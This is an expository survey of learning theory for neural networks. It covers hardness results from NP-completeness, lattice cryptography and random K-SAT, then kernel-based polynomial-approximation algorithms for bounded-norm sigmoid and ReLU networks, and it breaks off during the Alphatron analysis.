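# Structural assumptions that make neural networks provably learnable

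## The learning problem and the early hardness results

A neural network is a function made of simple units, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Practitioners find the weights by fitting examples, and this usually works. Learning theorists want to know whether any algorithm is guaranteed to take inputs labelled by an unknown network and find, in reasonable time, a function that predicts the network's output on new inputs. Without further assumptions, there is almost certainly no such algorithm, even for networks with a single layer of hidden units. Much of the theory has therefore been a search for restrictions on the network or the inputs that make one possible.

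### What counts as learning

The unit in question is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, t). A feedforward ReLU network passes an input vector x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases and applies the ReLU to every coordinate. Most of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = a_1 ReLU(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_k ReLU(w_k·x + b_k).

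Here x has d coordinates, the w_i are the hidden weight vectors, the a_i are the output weights, the b_i are the biases, and the width k is the number of hidden units. Counting hidden layers avoids confusion, since many papers call this a depth-2 network because they count the output as a layer. Some of those papers also put a ReLU on the output, which changes what the network can express.

Leslie Valiant set out the standard definition of successful learning in 1984, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the four decades of work that followed. An adversary picks a target function f from a known class and a probability distribution D over inputs. The learner, an algorithm that knows neither f nor D, receives independent examples (x, f(x)) with x drawn from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a function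 h whose error on fresh inputs from D is at most ε. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For yes/no labels, the error is the probability that h(x) and f(x) differ; for networks with real outputs, it is usually the mean squared error, E[(h(x) − f(x))²]. The accuracy ε matters more than the confidence δ, because one can make δ small by running the algorithm about log(1/δ) times and using a few extra examples to pick the best result.

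*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) defines an efficient learner as one that runs in time polynomial in the input dimension, the number of parameters, 1/ε and a bound B on the size of any weight or bias. For one-hidden-layer networks, fully polynomial time means that a single polynomial in d, k and 1/ε bounds the running time. A running time of d^k does not qualify, although it is polynomial in d for each fixed k.

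The definition so far covers the realizable case, where a network in the class generates the labels exactly. In the agnostic case, the labels are arbitrary, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best network in the class, even if that network does badly.

Learners also differ in what they may output. A proper learner must return a network of the same kind as the target, such as another network of width k. An improper learner may return any efficiently computable function, such as a much wider network or a polynomial.

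PAC learning asks only for prediction. Parameter recovery, which means finding the w_i, a_i and b_i themselves, is harder and sometimes impossible, because different weights can define the same function. Reordering the units changes nothing, and neither does doubling w_i and b_i while halving a_i. There are worse cases. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the four-unit network

ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x)

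is just the linear function (u + v)·x. No amount of data will reveal u and v separately, while ordinary least squares predicts the output perfectly.

### Enough data, not enough time

Data are not the bottleneck. Take a finite class H of functions with yes/no labels. A function whose error exceeds ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad function in the class survives is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm), and this falls to δ once

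m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

A network with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of at most 2^(32p) functions, so any function in the class that fits roughly 22p/ε examples is good enough. A somewhat different argument gives a similar result for real-valued outputs. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (Manurangsi and Reichman, 2018) shows that a number of examples polynomial in k/ε is enough when the inputs and hidden weight vectors lie in the unit ball.

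As Servedio points out, the bound covers even the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. But it gives no method for finding the function that fits, short of trying all 2^(32p) candidates. If P equalled NP, the search would be easy, and every class of this sort would be learnable in polynomial time. Any proof that learning such a class is hard therefore needs an unproved assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

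### Fitting a three-node network

The earliest hardness results for neural networks concerned the search for weights that fit a set of examples. In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has such weights, but his networks were irregular and their hidden layers grew with the number of inputs. A year later, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved the same for a network with only two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node is a threshold unit, which outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

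The two hidden nodes define two hyperplanes that cut the input space into four quadrants. If the output node computes an AND, fitting the data means finding two hyperplanes that put all the positive points, and no others, in one quadrant. Blum and Rivest showed that this is as hard as set splitting, an NP-complete problem. In set splitting, one is given a set S and a list of its subsets, and must divide S into two parts so that no listed subset lies wholly inside one part.

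"Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete" turns an instance of set splitting into points on the cube {0,1}^n. The origin is a positive point. Each element i of the set S becomes a negative point, the unit vector e_i. Each listed subset becomes a positive point, the sum of its members' unit vectors. Suppose two hyperplanes confine the positive points to a quadrant that contains no negative points. At least one hyperplane then separates e_i from the origin, so i can go in the part that corresponds to that hyperplane. If a listed subset fell wholly inside one part, a single hyperplane would separate all its unit vectors from the origin, and therefore their sum too. This is impossible because the sum is a positive point, so the splitting is valid. Conversely, a valid splitting directly gives the two hyperplanes. Six extra points in three new dimensions rule out output functions other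 than AND.

The theorem applies to one fixed network, and the same paper contains a good reason to interpret it cautiously. If the output node computes an XOR instead, training is again NP-complete (with three-valued inputs). But the XOR of two threshold units depends only on the sign of the product of two linear functions, which is a quadratic. A single threshold unit that also receives the products x_i x_j as inputs can therefore fit any data the XOR network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. In later terminology, proper learning, which must output a network of the original form, is hard here, but improper learning, which can output a different kind of model, is easy.

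### Hardness for every predictor

The form of a predictor doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict, and practitioners routinely train networks larger than the task requires. A convincing lower bound therefore also has to rule out improper learners, which can output predictors of any form. This is difficult to do with NP-hardness reductions. In the argument above, the hyperplanes encode a splitting, but a predictor of another form does not. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, identify this freedom in the choice of predictor as the main reason the status of most basic learning problems was still open thirty years after Valiant.

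In the 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to prove hardness results for improper learning, in which the learner's hypothesis can take any form. Anyone who holds the public key can encrypt messages they choose, and so can produce as many pairs of ciphertext and plaintext as they like. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn that function from examples, an eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages. So a class of functions that can express decryption in a secure system is not efficiently learnable, even improperly.

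The conclusion is stronger than NP-hardness of training because it rules out every efficient predictor, but it also requires a stronger assumption. Cryptography relies on problems that are hard on random instances, and no one knows how to derive the existence of such problems from P ≠ NP.

Kearns and Valiant applied the idea to fairly powerful circuits. Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, extended it to functions much closer to a small network. A halfspace is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, and an intersection of halfspaces is an AND of several such inequalities. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for PAC learning intersections of d^c halfspaces in d dimensions, for any constant c > 0, however small, would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for a well-studied lattice problem.

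A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors. The problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice, given that it is shorter than every non-parallel lattice vector by a factor of about n^1.5. Lattice problems have an advantage over factoring because an algorithm that solves a non-negligible fraction of random instances can be turned into one that solves every instance, so the security of the cryptography relies on worst-case hardness.

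### The reduction, worked through

Klivans and Sherstov used two cryptosystems due to Oded Regev. The 2005 one is simpler to illustrate because it uses only integers of modest size. The secret key is a vector s of n integers modulo a prime p between n² and 2n². The public key is a list of noisy linear equations in s, given as pairs (a, b) in which b equals a·s plus a small random error, modulo p. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender adds up a random selection of these pairs. To encrypt 1, the sender does the same and then adds ⌊p/2⌋ to the second component. A receiver who knows s computes b − a·s modulo p for the resulting pair (a, b). The result is near 0 if the bit was 0 and near p/2 if it was 1.

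An eavesdropper can make a training set by encrypting random bits. Suppose an efficient learner uses this set to produce a function h, of any form, that decrypts correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/n^c for some constant c. The eavesdropper can then use h to decrypt intercepted ciphertexts with a non-negligible advantage over guessing. Regev proved that any such advantage leads to an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating shortest vectors in lattices.

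It remains to write decryption as an AND of halfspaces. Let x be the ciphertext in binary. Modulo p, the quantity b − a·s is a weighted sum S(x) of the bits of x, with integer weights smaller than p in absolute value. The value of S can run well past p, over a range of length at most about p·n log p. Along this range the correct answer alternates between stretches of 0 and stretches of 1, so the decrypted bit is 1 exactly when S avoids every one of the roughly n log p intervals [l_i, r_i] that stand for 0. Avoiding an interval is a single inequality,

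q_i(x) = (S(x) − l_i)(S(x) − r_i) > 0.

This is quadratic in the bits of x, but the eavesdropper can compute all products of pairs of bits and give them to the learner as additional inputs. Each inequality is linear in the enlarged input, so decryption becomes an AND of about n log p halfspaces.

For example, when p = 17, remainders from 4 to 12 are nearer the middle and stand for 1, and the others stand for 0. If S ranges from −4 to 37, the intervals for 0 are [−4, 3], [13, 20] and [30, 37]. Each interval gives a product of the differences between S and its two endpoints. For S = 25 the three products are 29·22, 12·5 and (−5)·(−12), all positive, so the bit is 1. For S = 15 the middle product is 2·(−5) = −10, which is negative, so the bit is 0.

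The last step turns the AND into a ReLU network. The q_i take integer values, so q_i ≥ 1 when a test succeeds and q_i ≤ 0 when it fails. Put u_i = 1 − q_i. Then ReLU(u_i) − ReLU(u_i − 1) equals 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. The intervals do not overlap, which means that at most one test can fail, and therefore

f(x) = 1 − Σ_i [ReLU(u_i) − ReLU(u_i − 1)]

is exactly the decrypted bit. In the toy case with S = 15, the middle term is ReLU(11) − ReLU(10) = 1, the other two vanish, and f = 0. The constant 1 is itself a unit, with a zero weight vector and bias 1. With t intervals this is a one-hidden-layer network of width 2t + 1 with no activation on the output, and all its weights are polynomially large in n.

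Suppose an efficient learner for such networks returns h with mean squared error ε. We can use h to predict f(x) by guessing 1 when h(x) is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A guess is wrong only if |h(x) − f(x)| ≥ 1/2, which happens with probability at most 4ε, so the learner would break the cryptosystem. Padding the inputs with irrelevant coordinates can make the width an arbitrarily small power of the input dimension.

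For an arbitrary AND of k halfspaces with integer weights on Boolean inputs, several of the inequalities u_i ≤ 0 may fail at once. Applying a ReLU to the output handles this case. The network ReLU(1 − Σ_i ReLU(u_i)) has only k hidden units and equals 1 if all k inequalities hold and 0 otherwise.

Two features of the construction matter for what efficient algorithms might exploit. The first is the input distribution, which consists of ciphertexts together with all their pairwise products and is unlike any that a statistician would assume. The second is that the network subtracts one ReLU from another, which it must do to map each failure to exactly 1. The plain sum Σ_i ReLU(u_i) has only positive output weights and is also zero on exactly the ciphertexts of 1, but its value on the other ciphertexts depends on the secret key, so the eavesdropper, who knows only the bits, could not label examples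 with it.

### Random formulas and narrower networks

The lattice argument did not rule out efficient learners when the number of halfspaces grows very slowly. In 2014, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz ruled out most of the remaining cases under an assumption from outside cryptography. They studied DNF formulas, which are ORs of terms, each an AND of variables or negated variables. Valiant had shown in 1984 how to learn DNF formulas with a constant number of terms, but whether an improper algorithm could learn larger ones was still open.

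The assumption concerns K-SAT formulas, which are ANDs of clauses, each clause an OR of K variables or negated variables. A random K-SAT formula on n variables almost surely has no satisfying assignment once the number of clauses exceeds some constant times n. An algorithm refutes random K-SAT if it declares almost all random formulas unsatisfiable and never declares a satisfiable one unsatisfiable. The best algorithms known in 2014 needed around n^(K/2) clauses to do this. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that the required power of n grows without limit as K grows. As evidence, they cite proofs that two large families of algorithms, resolution-based solvers and a standard hierarchy of convex relaxations, fail below about n^(K/2) clauses.

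To get from formulas to learning, treat each clause as an example and each assignment as a hypothesis that labels clauses true or false. A satisfiable formula is then a data set, with every label "true", that some hypothesis fits, but the constant function "true" fits it too. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore collect the clauses into bundles of q clauses with no variable in common, treat the AND of each bundle as one example, and replace about half the bundles with fresh random ones labelled "false". A fixed assignment makes a random bundle true with probability (1 − 2^(−K))^q, which is negligible when q grows faster than log n, so a satisfying assignment of the original formula still fits the whole data set. But if the original formula was random, the labels are random and independent of the examples.

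No efficient learner can fit random labels on a large enough data set. If it uses r bits of data and internal randomness, it has at most 2^r possible outputs, while any fixed function gets three quarters of m random labels right with probability at most 2^(−m/8). When m is well above 8r, almost certainly every possible output does badly. One can therefore tell satisfiable formulas from random ones by running the learner and measuring the error of its hypothesis on the data set. Since m must exceed the learner's running time, which can be any polynomial in n, the assumption must cover arbitrarily high powers of n.

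A bundle is false when some clause in it has all its literals false. This condition is an OR of q ANDs, so after a suitable encoding of the inputs, the labels come from a DNF formula with q terms. Learning DNF formulas with slightly more than logarithmically many terms is therefore hard. The negation of such a formula is an intersection of q halfspaces, so learning intersections of that many halfspaces is also hard, as is learning one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of width q with an activation on the output. Even finding a predictor that beats random guessing by an inverse polynomial is hard.

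The assumption calls for some caution because its predecessor failed. The same two researchers, with Nati Linial, first built the framework on a broader conjecture about random constraint problems. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted that conjecture about a year later, as Daniely (2015) recounts in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*. The framework now rests on random K-SAT because that problem is much older and better studied. The lattice argument also supports the hardness conclusion, on unrelated grounds.

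Researchers have since proved hardness for fewer halfspaces, but under less familiar assumptions. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, rule out learning intersections of any number of halfspaces that grows with the dimension, however slowly, if certain very simple pseudorandom generators exist. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, reports that under better-established assumptions, hardness is known only for superlogarithmically many halfspaces. There has been hardly any progress on the smallest case. In the journal version of April 2026, Tiegel still listed as open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the intersection of two halfspaces under every distribution.

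### One ReLU is easy

A single unit, by contrast, is easy to learn when the labels are exactly y = ReLU(w·x + b). Every example with y > 0 gives a linear equation, w·x + b = y, and every example with y = 0 gives a linear inequality, w·x + b ≤ 0. Together these constraints form a linear program in w and b. The target satisfies all of them, so standard algorithms can find a solution in polynomial time. That solution fits all the data and, with enough examples, predicts well on new inputs. The argument holds for any input distribution. Manurangsi and Reichman include a proof that fitting is easy in this case, and Daniely and colleagues credit the distribution-free learning result to Kalai and Sastry in 2009 and Kakade and co-authors in 2011.

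Even here, a learner can predict perfectly while knowing almost nothing about w. This happens when w·x + b is negative on every input that D produces, because all labels are then zero.

The trick depends on knowing which linear piece each example comes from. With one unit, the label shows whether the unit is active, but with two, a positive label could come from either unit or both. Each guess about which units are active on which examples again yields a linear program, but the number of guesses can grow exponentially with the number of examples. Fitting two ReLUs is NP-hard even when the labels are realizable, and fitting a single ReLU is NP-hard without that assumption.

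### What a theorem can restrict

A theorem that guarantees efficient learning must exclude the networks and data sets in these reductions. It can restrict the inputs by fixing their distribution or at least bounding their length. It can restrict the weights, for example by bounding their norms, requiring the hidden weight vectors to be far from linearly dependent, or forbidding negative output weights. Or it can restrict the architecture by constraining the width or requiring units to share weights. Daniely and colleagues conclude from the known lower bounds that efficient learning of networks in general seems to need assumptions on both the inputs and the weights, because learning remains hard under strong assumptions on the weights alone and, for networks with two or more hidden layers, under Gaussian inputs alone.

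The most common first assumption is a fixed input distribution, and results on Boolean functions show how much this can speed up learning. According to Servedio, the fastest known algorithm for learning polynomial-size DNF formulas on n variables under arbitrary distributions takes time exponential in roughly n^(1/3). Under the uniform distribution, time n^(O(log n)) suffices for constant accuracy. A uniformly random input almost never satisfies a long term, so the learner can ignore long terms, but under an arbitrary distribution inputs might satisfy them often.

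For real-valued inputs the counterpart is the standard Gaussian, in which the d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Daniely and colleagues call it perhaps the most natural choice. Real images and text are nothing like it, and the reasons for its popularity are mostly mathematical. It looks the same in every direction, so the inputs contain no hidden structure of the sort that ciphertexts have, and any difficulty that remains must come from the network. It also makes averages computable. Whatever the dimension, w·x + b is a one-dimensional normal variable, and for two unit vectors u and v at angle θ,

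E[ReLU(u·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The mean squared error between two one-hidden-layer networks without biases is an explicit function of their output weights, the lengths of their hidden weight vectors, and the angles between those vectors.

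## Bounded weight norms and polynomial approximation, 2011–2017

The first broad positive results restricted the weights and assumed nothing about the input distribution except that inputs lie in the unit ball. If x has length at most 1 and w has length at most L, then w·x lies between −L and L, and on a short interval a continuous activation is close to a low-degree polynomial. Polynomials are easy to learn because they are linear in their coefficients. This approach does not cover the hard networks from cryptography, whose units switch on or off when a single bit of the input changes. Once the inputs are scaled to fit in the unit ball, such a sharp switch requires a very long weight vector.

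### From a unit to a linear function

Take a single unit σ(w·x), where σ is any activation. It needs no separate bias, since a bias is just the weight on an extra input coordinate that never changes. Choose a polynomial

p(t) = β_0 + β_1 t + … + β_N t^N

that stays within ε of σ(t) for every t in [−L, L]. Then p(w·x) is within ε of the unit's output on every input in the ball, whatever the distribution.

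As a function of x, p(w·x) is a sum of monomials in the d input coordinates. A learner could compute all the monomials and run ordinary regression on them, but there are about d^N of them. A kernel makes the list unnecessary. Let ψ(x) be the vector with one entry for every product of at most N coordinates of x, counting different orders separately. For d = 2 and N = 2 it is (1, x_1, x_2, x_1², x_1x_2, x_2x_1, x_2²). The inner product of two such vectors has a short formula,

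K(x, x') = ψ(x)·ψ(x') = 1 + x·x' + (x·x')² + … + (x·x')^N,

which takes about d + N operations to evaluate. A function that gives inner products of feature vectors in this way, without writing the vectors out, is a kernel.

The polynomial p(w·x) equals v·ψ(x) for a vector v whose entry for the product x_{k_1}⋯x_{k_j} is β_j w_{k_1}⋯w_{k_j}. Summing the squares of these entries gives

‖v‖² = Σ_j β_j² ‖w‖^{2j} ≤ Σ_j β_j² L^{2j}.

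Call the right-hand side B. A network with output weights a_1, …, a_k corresponds to the vector a_1v_1 + … + a_kv_k, whose length is at most (|a_1| + … + |a_k|)√B by the triangle inequality. The approximation error also grows by a factor of |a_1| + … + |a_k|, so the width k matters only through this sum.

Kernel regression then searches for the vector of bounded length whose predictions best fit the m examples. Although the search space is enormous, the best vector is always a combination α_1ψ(x_1) + … + α_mψ(x_m) of the examples' own feature vectors, because any component perpendicular to all of them adds length without changing the predictions on the data. So the learner solves a convex problem in m unknowns and predicts with h(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x_i, x). By standard theory, about B·N/ε² examples are enough for a single unit and a loss function of bounded slope. This number does not depend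 on the dimension, and the running time is polynomial in m and d. The method is improper, and the resources it needs depend almost entirely on B, and therefore on how large the coefficients of p have to be.

### Sigmoids

*Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010; journal version 2011) approximates a single sigmoid unit by a polynomial of bounded norm. The goal was to learn threshold units from arbitrarily noisy labels. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and with a long weight vector it is close to a threshold except near the boundary. The paper uses the kernel 1/(1 − ½ x·x'), which is the sum of all powers of ½ x·x' and so covers polynomials of every degree. Under this kernel, the polynomial Σ_j β_j (w·x)^j with unit vector w has squared norm Σ_j 2^j β_j². The algorithm uses a bound on this norm but does not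 use the sigmoid itself. The one predictor it returns therefore has error not much higher than that of any unit whose activation has coefficients satisfying the bound.

To bound the degree, they expanded the sigmoid in Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family whose values stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. The coefficients of such an expansion shrink at a rate set by the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. The sigmoid is singular where e^(−t) = −1, and the nearest such points are ±iπ. Rescaling [−L, L] to [−1, 1] brings them to a distance π/L from the interval, and the bound on the coefficients falls by a factor of 1 + π/L with each degree. In terms of the weight norm L, their estimate says that degree

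N = ⌈ ln((2 + L/π)/(πε)) / ln(1 + π/L) ⌉

is enough. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1 this gives N = 11. For large L the degree grows roughly as L log(L/ε).

A polynomial can have large coefficients even when its values are small, because its terms can cancel. For example, the Chebyshev polynomial 8t⁴ − 8t² + 1 has coefficients as large as 8 but stays between −1 and 1 for t in [−1, 1]. In general, if a polynomial of degree N stays between −1 and 1 on this interval, the squares of its coefficients sum to at most about 6^N. Substituting the degree needed to approximate the sigmoid gives a running time of (L/ε)^{O(L)}, which matches the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and is polynomial in 1/ε for fixed L.

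In the example with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, inputs with 100 coordinates have about 4.7 × 10^14 monomials of degree at most 11. The bound on B is about 4 × 10^8, and it is the same for a million coordinates. Multiplying this bound by N/ε² still gives an impractically large number of examples, so the benefit is in how that number scales with the number of coordinates.

The result also improved on an older method for learning with a margin. A halfspace has margin μ if the inputs stay at least a distance μ from its boundary, and a sigmoid needs a weight norm of 1/μ, up to a logarithmic factor, to approximate it. In 2000, Ben-David and Simon searched through all sets of about 1/μ² training examples, which takes time exponential in roughly 1/μ². The kernel method takes time exponential in about 1/μ.

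### Many units and many layers

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) studies networks whose activation is already a polynomial, t². These networks lose no essential expressive power, since one of depth about T log T can carry out any T-step computation. A network with h hidden layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 2^h, so for constant depth a learner can run linear regression on the monomials. Learning becomes hard once the depth reaches the order of log d.

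A more practical method for networks with one hidden layer adds one unit at a time. If the current network has errors r_1, …, r_m on the examples, their correlation with a new unit (w·x)² is wᵀRw, where R is the average of r_i x_i x_iᵀ. The best unit vector w is therefore an eigenvector of R, which is easy to compute. No comparably easy method exists for a ReLU or a sigmoid.

Livni and colleagues used polynomial networks to approximate sigmoid networks. They assumed that every input coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value and that the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most L, so the unit's input again lies in [−L, L]. They fitted the monomials directly, so learning a network with one hidden layer takes time about d^{O(L log(L/ε))}. This is polynomial in d when L and ε are fixed, but the exponent is so large that the method is of little use unless d is small.

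A year later Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, returned to kernels and extended them to deeper networks. Their recursive kernel method starts from K_0(x, x') = x·x' and applies the same formula once for each hidden layer:

K_p(x, x') = 1 / (2 − K_{p−1}(x, x')).

If a function is linear in the features of K_{p−1}, then applying an activation with a power series makes it linear in the features of K_p. The norms follow a recursion as well. Suppose each weight vector in the first layer has length at most L, and the absolute values of the weights entering any later unit sum to at most L. Start with R_0 = L and set

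R_p = L · √(Σ_j 2^{j+1} β_j² R_{p−1}^{2j}).

A network with h hidden layers then has norm at most R_h. Each layer's contribution is a weighted sum of vectors, and by the triangle inequality, its length is at most L times that of the longest vector, regardless of how many vectors there are. The guarantee therefore depends on L and the depth, but not on the number of neurons.

For the t² activation, R_h is polynomial in L at any fixed depth. For the other activations Zhang and colleagues considered, a smooth step and a smoothed ReLU, the sum inside the square root grows exponentially in R_{p−1}². With L = 3 and a single hidden layer of smoothed ReLUs, their bound on the norm is about 4 × 10^27, and a second hidden layer puts that number inside another exponential. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for constant L and depth, but the constants are far too large for any computer to run it.

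In their experiments on handwritten digits, they set the norm bound to 100. With 10,000 training images, the four-layer kernel misclassified 3.1% of test digits, against 5.0% for a fully connected network with 500 hidden units and 2.1% for LeNet5, a convolutional network. On digits with pictures in the background, the kernel's error rose to 22%, compared with 9% for LeNet5. The kernel is evidently a reasonable classifier, but the experiments do not test the theorem, because the norm bound they used was not the theorem's.

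### Why L stays in the exponent

Every running time so far is at least exponential in L, except those for polynomial activations. Under the lattice assumption of Klivans and Sherstov, much of this dependence is unavoidable, because no algorithm can run in time polynomial in L.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this for a single sigmoid with noisy labels. Suppose the labels come from an AND of k halfspaces. Whenever the AND is false, at least one halfspace is false, so some halfspace is false on at least 1/k of the negative examples. That halfspace is true on all the positive ones. Either it or the constant answer "false" is therefore right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2k²). An agnostic learner for single halfspaces would find a predictor nearly as good. Boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, would then produce an accurate predictor of the AND. The halfspaces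 in the cryptographic construction have integer weights of polynomial size, so sigmoids with polynomially large L approximate them closely. A sigmoid learner that ran in time polynomial in L and 1/ε would therefore solve the lattice problem.

For a network the labels need not be noisy. Zhang and colleagues took T sigmoids steep enough that each is within 1/(4T) of 0 or 1 on every input, and combined them as

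4(σ_1(x) + … + σ_T(x)) − (4T − 2).

This is at least 1 when all T inequalities hold and at most −1 when any of them fails, so its sign equals the AND of the inequalities. They proved the same for ReLU-like activations by writing each step as a difference of two units. Livni and colleagues had stated a stronger result, for any number of hidden units that grows with the dimension, but they relied on the conjecture about random constraint problems, which has since been refuted. The lattice version requires T to be a small power of d.

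These lower bounds rule out polynomial dependence on L, but the kernel method's dependence is exponential. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the gap between the two as their main open problem.

### The kink in the ReLU

The recursive kernel method does not cover the ReLU, which has no power series around 0 because its slope jumps there. The smoothed ReLU differs from it by 1/(2π), about 0.16, at 0. Sharpening the smoothed curve by a factor of s reduces this gap, ε, to about 0.16/s, but the norm bound then grows exponentially in s², and therefore in 1/ε².

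Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, avoided the power series. They approximated the ReLU directly by a polynomial of finite degree and used the finite kernel 1 + x·x' + … + (x·x')^N. At low accuracy this is easy. On [−1, 1], the quadratic

1/16 + t/2 + t²/2

is never more than 1/16 from ReLU(t). Its squared coefficients sum to about 0.5. For a ReLU with a unit weight vector and ε = 0.1, then, degree 2 is enough, B is tiny, and quadratic regression does the job.

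For the ReLU, higher accuracy requires a much higher degree. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, approximating the ReLU reduces to approximating |t|. Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that the best polynomial of degree N approximates |t| on [−1, 1] with an error of about 0.28/N, and the error for the ReLU is half of that. A weight vector of length L stretches the function by L, so an error of ε requires a degree of about 0.14L/ε. The table compares the degrees for the ReLU and the sigmoid; the sigmoid entries are upper bounds from the formula above.

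| Unit | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, L = 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sigmoid, L = 10 | 11 | 19 | 28 |
| ReLU, L = 1 | 2 | about 14 | about 140 |
| ReLU, L = 10 | about 14 | about 140 | about 1,400 |

When a polynomial approximates a sigmoid, each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds a fixed amount to the degree N, so 6^N grows only as a power of 1/ε. This is because the sigmoid's singularities lie off the real line, which makes its Chebyshev coefficients shrink geometrically. The ReLU has a kink inside the interval of approximation, so its coefficients shrink only like 1/n², and each extra digit multiplies the degree by ten. For a ReLU with L = 1, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 raises 6^N from about 10^11 to about 10^109.

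No choice of polynomial avoids the exponential dependence on 1/ε. Suppose some polynomial or power series with Σ_j β_j² ≤ B is within ε of the ReLU on [−1, 1]. For |t| ≤ 1/2, the terms above degree N add up to less than √B/2^N, so dropping every term above degree log₂(√B/ε) leaves a polynomial within 2ε of the ReLU on [−1/2, 1/2]. Because this polynomial approximates a kink, its degree must be at least of order 1/ε. Hence B is at least 2^{Ω(1/ε)}. This argument concerns approximation at every point of the interval. A distribution that rarely puts inputs near the kink would be easier, but a guarantee for all distributions cannot assume this.

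Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns a single ReLU with a unit weight vector in time 2^{O(1/ε)} times a polynomial in d. It works for arbitrary labels and any distribution on the unit sphere, and its running time stays polynomial in d as long as ε shrinks no faster than 1/log d. They also proved a version of this result in which the learner must almost never predict a positive value where the true label is zero.

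For a one-hidden-layer network of width k with unit hidden weight vectors and an output weight vector of length 1, the absolute output weights sum to at most √k. Each unit then needs accuracy ε/√k, and the running time becomes 2^{O(√k/ε)} times a polynomial in d. With sigmoids instead of ReLUs, the same analysis gives a running time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even for arbitrary labels.

The sigmoid result is less surprising than it looks, because a sigmoid with a unit weight vector is nearly linear. On [−1, 1] the sigmoid is within 0.02 of the line 1/2 + t/4. A network of these units can be strongly nonlinear only by adding up many small curvatures, and the norm bound limits this by restricting the output weights. A ReLU, by contrast, has a kink at zero however short its weight vector is.

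### Arbitrary labels and sparse parities

A single ReLU is easy to learn by linear programming when the labels are exact. Goel and colleagues showed that with arbitrary labels, it is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise. In that problem, each input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of k unknown bits are 1, except that some labels are wrong. The best algorithm they cite takes time about d^{0.8k}, and a polynomial-time algorithm when k grows with d would be a major surprise.

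The reduction goes through ANDs of variables. On bits, the AND of x_1, …, x_k is exactly

ReLU(x_1 + … + x_k − (k − 1)),

since the sum exceeds k − 1 only when every bit is 1. An agnostic learner for one ReLU on bit strings is therefore also an agnostic learner for ANDs, and Feldman and Kothari had already shown that such a learner could find sparse parities. This rules out even a running time of g(ε) times a polynomial in d, for any function g whatever.

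The algorithm with running time 2^{O(1/ε)} does not contradict this, because it works on the unit sphere. A string of d bits can have length √d. Dividing the strings by about √d fits them into the unit ball, but the ReLU above then needs a weight vector of length about k√d. One can instead keep a unit weight vector and shrink both the labels and ε by a factor of k√d. With this rescaling, a learner whose running time was polynomial in both d and 1/ε would find sparse parities in polynomial time. So with arbitrary labels, even one unit-norm ReLU on the unit ball has no fully polynomial algorithm if sparse parities are hard. Goel and colleagues saw no reason to believe that 2^{O(1/ε)} was the best possible dependence.

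### Alphatron

Applying an activation u to the output makes kernel regression non-convex, even when u is known. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) handles this by restricting the label noise. It assumes that the average label at each input x is exactly u(f(x)), where f is a one-hidden-layer network and u is non-decreasing with bounded slope. This allows random noise in the labels but not adversarial noise.

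Their algorithm, Alphatron, keeps one number α_i for each training example, starting from zero. Its current predictor is

h(x) = u(α_1K(x, x_1) + … + α_mK(x, x_m)),

and each round adds λ(y_i − h(x_i))/m to every α_i, where λ is a step size. After enough rounds it returns the predictor that did best on held-out data. The update is gradient descent on the squared error in feature space with the derivative of u left out, and training very wide networks by gradient descent later turned out to have a similar kernel description.

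Leaving out the derivative is what makes the proof work. Suppose for simplicity that there is no noise, that f(x) = v·ψ(x) exactly, that the feature vectors have length at most 1 and that u has slope at most 1. Let v_t be the vector after t rounds and E_t its mean squared error on the examples. Because u never decreases and never rises faster than its argument,

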